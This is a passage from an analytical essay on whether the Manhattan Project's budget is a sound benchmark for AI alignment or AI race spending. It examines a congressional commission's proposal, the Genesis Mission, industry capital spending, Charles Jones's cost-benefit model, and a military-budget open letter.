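The timing of the wartime spending also weakens the argument for matching its scale. Physicists achieved the first nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and Roosevelt approved the full program later that month. The project spent $16 million in 1942 and $939 million in 1944, so most of the money came after an experiment had shown that the central idea worked. Nobody has run a comparable experiment for aligning superintelligent AI, so the wartime budget is better evidence for spending heavily after such a result than before it. A supporter of the San Francisco Project could reply that governments should spend more now to get that result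 sooner, but the Manhattan Project's early research cost little compared with its factories.

### Racing to build advanced AI

The same comparison is also used to argue for spending the money on building more powerful AI. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report.

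The commission named no sum. Tong noted in the Reuters article *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. It asked for two powers that resemble the wartime project's, and neither request concerns safety. The first was authority for the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The second was a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the system that lets government orders go ahead of other customers' orders. The Manhattan Project relied on ratings of the same kind.

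The recommendation therefore depends on the claim that China is racing toward AGI, not on the cost of the atomic bomb. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit periods of rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. Even if he is right, the Manhattan Project is an awkward example of a race, because the German program that American scientists feared never came close to a bomb. Rosenblatt wrote that China had not made the investments in computing it needed to compete, while others thought it was especially good at building data centers and power plants quickly.

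Berg and Ho supplied the numbers that the commission left out. They said they wanted to know how much computing a national AI project could bring together, and were neither recommending nor predicting one. Their calculation uses $244 billion a year for three years, the equivalent of NASA's share at the height of Apollo, rather than the Manhattan Project's $122 billion a year.

They assumed that 80% of the money would go on hardware, that a dollar would buy 30% more computing power each year, and that the chips would then spend 100 days (8.64 million seconds) training one model. At 2025 prices, each dollar bought 22 billion operations per second. The last two factors below allow for chips running at 40% of their full speed and for a less precise kind of arithmetic that is twice as fast:

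0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

That is roughly 5,600 times the computing that went into GPT-4. Using the Manhattan Project's 0.4% halves the result to about 2,800 times GPT-4. Berg and Ho's headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, is higher than either because they also made a second estimate. They projected the sales of the chipmaker NVIDIA and assumed that one project controlled most of the AI chips in the country, equal to about 27 million H100s, which gave 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Running those chips would take 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought the government could arrange it.

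Spending $244 billion a year for three years comes to $732 billion, almost three times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project as a share of GDP. The wartime project reached 0.4% of GDP for only one year. Describing the 2 × 10²⁹ figure as "an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project" is therefore misleading, because reaching it would require either much more money or control of chips that companies have already bought.

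Berg and Ho estimated that putting the country's existing AI chips under one organization would by itself give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. A government could do this for far less than 0.4% of GDP, although it would have to take control of the chips or pay to use them.

The calculation shows that the United States could afford to build much larger models, but it doesn't show that the country should build them. The same $122 billion could pay for about 87 years of alignment research at the middle estimate of current spending, and the size of the wartime budget is not a reason to choose one use over the other.

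Opponents of a race mostly argue about the kind of project it would be rather than its cost. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer an open, civilian program like Apollo, with safety research as one of seven aims. They say that the Manhattan and Apollo programs each took about 0.4% of GDP annually, equal to $100 billion today. The dollar figure is a little low, since 0.4% of 2025 GDP is over $120 billion, and "annually" is wrong for the Manhattan Project, which averaged about half that share. But if the two programs did take similar shares of GDP, cost can't be a reason to prefer one model to the other. Chessen and Martell base their case on trust, because they expect that a secret military program would make the public suspicious of AI and encourage China to race.

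*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Schmidt and two co-authors think a government pushing for superintelligent AI wrongly assumes its rivals would accept permanent inferiority, when they might sabotage the project instead. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which a race would make harder. If these critics are right, a larger budget could make the United States less safe, even if the country could easily afford it.

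### How officials present the Genesis Mission

American officials have used the comparison mainly to convey urgency. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and later wrote on X that it was "the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. When President Trump launched the Genesis Mission that November, Wright cited the Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

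Trump's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its deadlines are tight. For example, the energy secretary has 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show that the new computing platform works on at least one of them. But the order contains no budget and depends on whatever money Congress provides, whereas a few congressional leaders gave the Manhattan Project a blank check.

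Agencies have since announced much smaller amounts than the Manhattan Project spent. If they spent the entire $5 billion promised in July 2026 within one year, it would equal 38% of the wartime project's peak-year spending in constant dollars, or 4% when both are measured as shares of GDP. But they will spread it over more than one year. According to GovConWire, the Department of War's commitments should exceed $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, and one $60 million investment in nuclear energy covers three years. Garimella put the administration's 2027 request for the whole program at $1.2 billion, which is less than the department's figure alone, so the two figures must measure different things.

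Some of the money may also replace other research spending. The week of the announcement, the White House's top science adviser said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Officials can reasonably compare the two programs' urgency, but the comparison doesn't hold for their budgets.

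### Counting AI spending in Manhattan Projects

Commentators also use the Manhattan Project as a unit for measuring the AI industry. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) puts investment in AI since 2013 at nearly $1.6 trillion, against $36 billion for the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. The AI total is about 44 times as large, but it built up over about 13 years while the project lasted about four, so the yearly rate is about 14 times as high.

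The investor Tunguz compares AI with other big American programs as a share of GDP, but he overstates the Manhattan Project's peak year. His table lists the project at $36 billion and 0.9% of GDP. These figures cover the whole project, although he notes that every entry shows a single peak year. The peak year cost $16.7 billion, adjusted by the CPI, and took 0.41% of GDP. Tunguz puts AI infrastructure at 1.6% of GDP, which is less than twice the Manhattan Project's share in his table but nearly four times its actual peak-year share.

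Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is about $740 billion, or 20 to 26 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, based on the widely quoted figures of $37.3 billion and $28 billion. The table uses slightly lower costs, calculated from $1.89 billion, and includes other possible units.

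| Unit | Size of one unit, 2025 dollars | Units in $740 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole project, CPI | $34.6 billion | 21 |
| Whole project, GDP deflator | $27.4 billion | 27 |
| Whole project, GDP share | $259 billion | 2.9 |
| Peak year, GDP deflator | $13.3 billion | 56 |
| Peak year, GDP share | $125 billion | 5.9 |

Since $740 billion is one year's spending, the two peak-year rows are the fairer comparisons. After adjusting for inflation, the companies plan to spend 56 times as much as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year, but only about six times as much relative to the size of the economy. The second figure is slightly too high because some of the spending happens outside the United States. The four companies also plan to spend about as much in 2026 as Berg and Ho's imagined national project would in three years, although not all of the companies' spending is for AI.

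In every row, building AI infrastructure is a larger undertaking than the Manhattan Project was. People who want more alignment funding often also treat such totals as evidence that alignment is neglected. Rosenblatt, for example, wrote that $200 billion was spent on training AI models in 2024, then argued that the country was overlooking alignment. His figure probably includes far more than training, since OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion.

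The middle estimate of alignment spending, $1.4 billion, is 0.2% of $740 billion, and the low and high estimates are 0.03% and 0.5%. These percentages are not alignment's share of AI spending. Most of the alignment money comes from philanthropies and from AI companies that are not among the four. The $740 billion includes computers for ordinary cloud services and advertising, and it buys assets that will last for years, whereas a salary pays for one year's work. An industry total would also count some of it twice, because Microsoft buys chips and then charges OpenAI for using them.

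A company's own accounts are a better basis for calculating the share. The middle estimate of Anthropic's alignment spending, $448 million a year, is about 1% of the company's operating expenses, compared with about 0.2% when the share is calculated from capital spending. Anthropic's published figure for all safety work is about 6% of research computing. An article could call any of these percentages "the share of AI spending that goes to safety", though the largest is about thirty times the smallest.

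A low share is not proof of neglect either, since research was only 7.6% of the Manhattan Project's cost. The same share of $740 billion would be $56 billion. But the wartime research was about making the bomb work, so its nearest equivalent today is research on making models more capable, not on alignment.

Alignment's share of capital spending can also change while alignment research stays the same. For example, if Amazon canceled a $10 billion data center meant for retail customers, the share would rise slightly.

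## Can a historical budget show how much alignment should receive?

A historical budget can't show how much alignment should receive, because it records what a country spent on one problem, not what the same money would achieve on another. The argument from the Manhattan Project usually runs like this:

1. The United States faced a grave threat in the 1940s and spent 0.4% of its GDP in one year on meeting it.
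2. Advanced AI is a comparable threat.
3. The United States should therefore spend about 0.4% of GDP a year, or $125 billion, on alignment.

The conclusion also requires that the next dollar spent on alignment reduce the risk by enough to be worth spending. Suppose a flood and an earthquake each have a 10% chance of destroying a town. A $1 million levee would cut the flood risk to 2%, while $1 million spent on predicting earthquakes would cut the earthquake risk only to 9.9%. The two threats are equally serious, but the town should build the levee first. A second levee might lower the flood risk only from 2% to 1.9%, so the first levee's success doesn't show how much another $1 million would help.

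The first premise is also weaker because nobody decided in 1942 that a possible German bomb justified spending 0.4% of GDP. Officials approved a much cheaper plan, and the cost rose as the factories proved harder to build. An easier way to separate uranium would have made the budget much smaller without changing the threat.

### The energy precedent

Supporters of energy research made the same argument after oil prices rose in the 2000s. Stine's 2009 comparison of federal energy research with the Manhattan Project gives several measures, with amounts in 2008 dollars.

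| Measure | Manhattan Project | Energy research | Energy as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $22 billion over 5 years | $118 billion over 35 years | 5.4 |
| Average year | $4 billion | $3 billion | 0.75 |
| Average year, 1975–1980 only | $4 billion | $7 billion | 1.75 |
| Peak-year share of federal spending | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Peak-year share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.25 |

People on both sides of a debate over the energy budget could cite correct figures. Someone who wanted a larger budget could cite the last row and ask Congress to quadruple it. An opponent could answer that energy research already received three-quarters as much per year as the Manhattan Project, or more than five times as much in total.

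The GDP row also understates how much more money was needed to match the project's share in 2008. The 0.1% dates from 1980, when energy funding peaked. In 2008, the $3 billion budget was only about 0.02% of GDP. Matching the Manhattan Project's average annual spending would have taken another $1 billion a year, but matching its peak share of GDP would have taken about $59 billion a year, twenty times the existing budget.

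In the late 1970s, the government spent more per year on energy research than it had on the bomb, but people generally view that program as less successful. Its best-known failure was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to support large projects that companies considered too risky. It closed in 1986, after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support.

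Stine warned that comparing energy research with the Manhattan Project had limits because the Manhattan Project had one goal, to build a bomb, and one customer, the government. Energy research had to provide a variety of energy sources, protect the environment and produce technology that private companies could sell, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

Alignment has similar problems. Researchers disagree about what the word covers, and the main customers are AI companies, which might not adopt a method that makes their models slower or more expensive. Energy research at least had measurable goals. A 2009 bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence included a large solar plant that would produce electricity for no more than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, though the House rejected the plan 256 to 172. Aligning superintelligent AI has no agreed target of that kind.

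### Starting from the value of lives

The main alternative to using a historical budget is to estimate what reducing the risk is worth and how much the spending would reduce it. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* does this for the risk of human extinction from AI, using a cost-benefit model.

Jones's basic case uses the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It is a way of adding up what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. For a 1% risk, the same value gives:

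1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. People could spread the payment over 20 years, which would be $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. For all 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion.

This figure is the most that removing the entire risk would be worth, so it isn't a budget. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls the calculation incomplete because it leaves out how effective the spending would be.

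The full model adds effectiveness. A typical person divides income, y, between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk, x. The person chooses x to get the highest value of:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the person's future life, and β reduces that value because it lies in the future. The best choice satisfies:

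u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the benefit of consuming one more dollar, and the right side is the benefit of spending that dollar on safety. The term δ′(x) measures how much the next dollar changes the risk, which a historical budget does not show.

Jones rearranges this into a formula for s, the share of income to spend:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180 years of consumption, because $10 million is roughly 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the result is:

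0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones thinks an effectiveness of at least 0.01 is plausible but offers no measurement of it.

### The assumed effectiveness

To find the best budget more precisely, Jones has to assume how the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−αx))

In the baseline case, the risk without any spending, δ₀, is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it (φ = 0.5). The last parameter, α, sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones chooses it so that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

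On these assumptions, the model's best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, almost 40 times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain numbers. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

The best budget is zero when even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones has a quick test for this, which multiplies three numbers: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years of spending, and the value of removing that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best budget is zero. In the baseline case it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, it would be 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6. Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, and an error of that size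 would change the best budget from about $4.9 trillion a year to zero.

The published budgets also appear too high, even if all of Jones's assumptions are right. Lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point would save an expected 850,000 American lives. If that took a year's GDP, about $30.8 trillion, each life would cost $36 million, more than three times the $10 million value used in the model. Even the first dollars, which do the most good in the model, would save lives at about $26 million each.

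The likely cause is that the model values a life in years of consumption but counts the consumption people give up over ten years as only one year's. The last column of this table counts all ten years and changes nothing else.

| Case | Published share of GDP | Share when all ten years count |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
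| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| Future generations count, equal in number to people alive today | 29.5% | About 5% |
| 5% risk | Not given | About 8% |

After the correction, spending is still worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 2.4%, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged. At a 5% risk, the best budget is about $2.6 trillion a year. But the result depends more on the size of the risk than Jones suggests. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jones was still citing the 8% average in January 2026 and said that even a 1% risk would justify economically large action.

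The published column also shows that more effective spending can call for a smaller budget, so a large budget is not evidence that a program works well. When spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk.

Jones's more modest proposal is to spend a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, which he calls easy to justify. This happens to be close to the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, and it is about 70 times the middle estimate of current alignment spending. Like the 1% figure, it covers more than alignment, and justifying it still requires an estimate of how effective the spending would be.

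*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats how productive safety research will be as the central unknown. In its model, researchers build up safety knowledge using the same computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Gan says the numerical results of a similar model come from judgments about risk, not estimated probabilities of catastrophe.

### Disputed risks

Jones bases the 1% figure partly on a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. The median respondent put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, so 1% looks cautious. But Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, quotes a critic of the survey who says that people already worried about extinction funded, worded and analyzed it. Another critic, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, objects that many of its questions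 took the perspective of people who expect disaster. Lashkari adds that such estimates are prone to overconfidence and sensitive to wording.

This makes it hard to tell whether the true risk is 1% or 5%, though it doesn't show that the risk is below 1%. In the corrected model, the difference between 1% and 5% determines whether the best budget is zero or trillions of dollars.

How much alignment should receive also depends on attitudes toward risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what chance of immediate extinction a society should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 30% a year. The answer is about 45% if people value extra consumption highly even when they are already rich, but about 0.28% if its value falls somewhat faster as they get richer. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. The lower figure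 supports placing a high value on avoiding the risk, but neither figure shows how much of the risk research could remove.

Jones gives no weight to future generations in the main case, which avoids one common objection. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even if they accept no special duty to people not yet born.

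### Other precedents and cheaper ways to save lives

Jones also uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile for AI. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Lashkari points out that COVID-19 precautions were easier to define than an investment in AI safety would be.

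Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but uses a precedent that gives a much lower number: US spending on protection from asteroids. An impact that devastates the country has a probability of about 2.4 in a million each year, and Chevalier guesses that a program costing at most $3 billion has halved that. Over ten years, the program would save about 4,000 expected American lives at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses for a life ten years from now.

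The asteroid budget may be low because the public cares less about extinction than Jones assumes, or has trouble judging tiny probabilities. Each country may also hope others will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Chevalier expects this to be a bigger problem for AI, because a country that doesn't pay for safety could also profit from developing AI faster. But the budget could also be low because the job was cheap. A town that saves lives with a $1,000 guardrail hasn't shown that it would refuse to pay more, so low spending doesn't prove that people place a low value on the lives at risk.

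There may also be cheaper ways to save lives. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, used Jones's results to argue that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times what the world spent on AI safety in 2024. A reader replied that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in Jones's model. Impatient_Longtermist answered that Jones was addressing American policymakers, who use the $10 million figure and mostly count American lives.

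That is a fair account of Jones's aim, but the $5,000 is what it costs to save a life, whereas the $10 million is the most that people would pay to save one. To compare AI safety with the charities, we need the cost of saving a life through AI safety, which again depends on how effective the spending is. On Jones's baseline assumption, spending a year's GDP on AI safety would save about 20 million expected lives if everyone in the world counts. That is $1.5 million per life, so the charities would be 300 times cheaper.

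Jones's assumption about effectiveness may be far too pessimistic for a small field, where the first projects could be the most useful. Alignment research costs about $1.4 billion a year on the middle estimate. To match the charities' cost per life saved, each year's work would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, and nobody has a reliable way to check whether it does.

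### The military-budget letter

In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, Lee instead uses the American military budget as a benchmark, comparing about $800 billion a year with about $0.1 billion for AI safety. Lee argues that anyone who spends 8,000 times less on AI safety must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller.

Lee assumes that the military risk to a powerful country is no worse than an 8% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of all people by 2100. Dividing that chance by 8,000 gives 0.001% for AI. In one forecasting study, the median forecaster with a strong record put the chance of an AI catastrophe that large at 2.1%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. Lee concludes that policymakers must either spend much more or be almost certain that all these people are wrong.

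The two budgets differ in scope. The $0.1 billion is an older, low estimate for the whole world, while the $800 billion comes from one government. Using the middle estimates for 2026, American military spending is about 570 times all alignment spending and about 17,000 times what governments spend on alignment.

A more serious gap is the one in the Manhattan Project argument, and Lee fills it in a footnote. The letter assumes that an extra 10% on either budget would reduce its risk by a similar proportion. Jones's method shows why this matters. If a country faces both risks and divides its money in the best way, then:

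AI budget ÷ military budget = (AI effectiveness × AI risk) ÷ (military effectiveness × military risk)

If military and AI spending are equally effective, the budgets should be in proportion to the risks, as Lee claims, provided the military budget is about right. If the risks are equal but AI spending is 100 times less effective, the AI budget should be $8 billion instead of $800 billion. That is still more than five times the middle estimate for alignment, so there would be a case for more money even if Lee's assumption of equal effectiveness were badly wrong.

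Lee argues that uncertainty about effectiveness shouldn't reduce the budget much. If money has a 50% chance of working as well against AI risk as against military risk, and otherwise does nothing, it is half as effective on average. The arithmetic is right, but the 50% is a guess. A skeptic who put the chance at 1% would divide the budget by 100.

Commenters on the letter objected that armies can order more of the equipment they already have and pay for research to improve it, while it isn't clear how anyone would buy AI safety. Another commenter thought that spending more might speed up AI development instead of making it safer. Lee replied that an extra $1 billion would multiply alignment funding several times over while adding less than 1% to spending on more capable AI, even if it raised both by the full amount.

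Lee answered the first objection with a hypothetical. Suppose a country's enemies build swarms of drones that easily destroy its tanks and ships, and every defense it tests fails. Lee argued that the country would keep looking for a solution, not cut its military budget by a factor of 100 because nobody knew one. The commenter still disagreed, replying that "concrete plans translate into a budget". Lee then suggested uses for the money, including better network security at AI companies, grants for researchers and a reserve to compensate people and businesses if governments had to shut AI systems down.

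The drone example is a good argument against giving up, but it doesn't support any particular sum. A sensible army would test many defenses on a small scale before ordering thousands of any one. It could also fly a drone at each defense to see whether it worked. Testing a method meant to control AI more capable than any that exists is much harder. Lee's list would give policymakers a better starting point than the $800 billion if someone worked out what each item would cost and how to tell whether it had helped.
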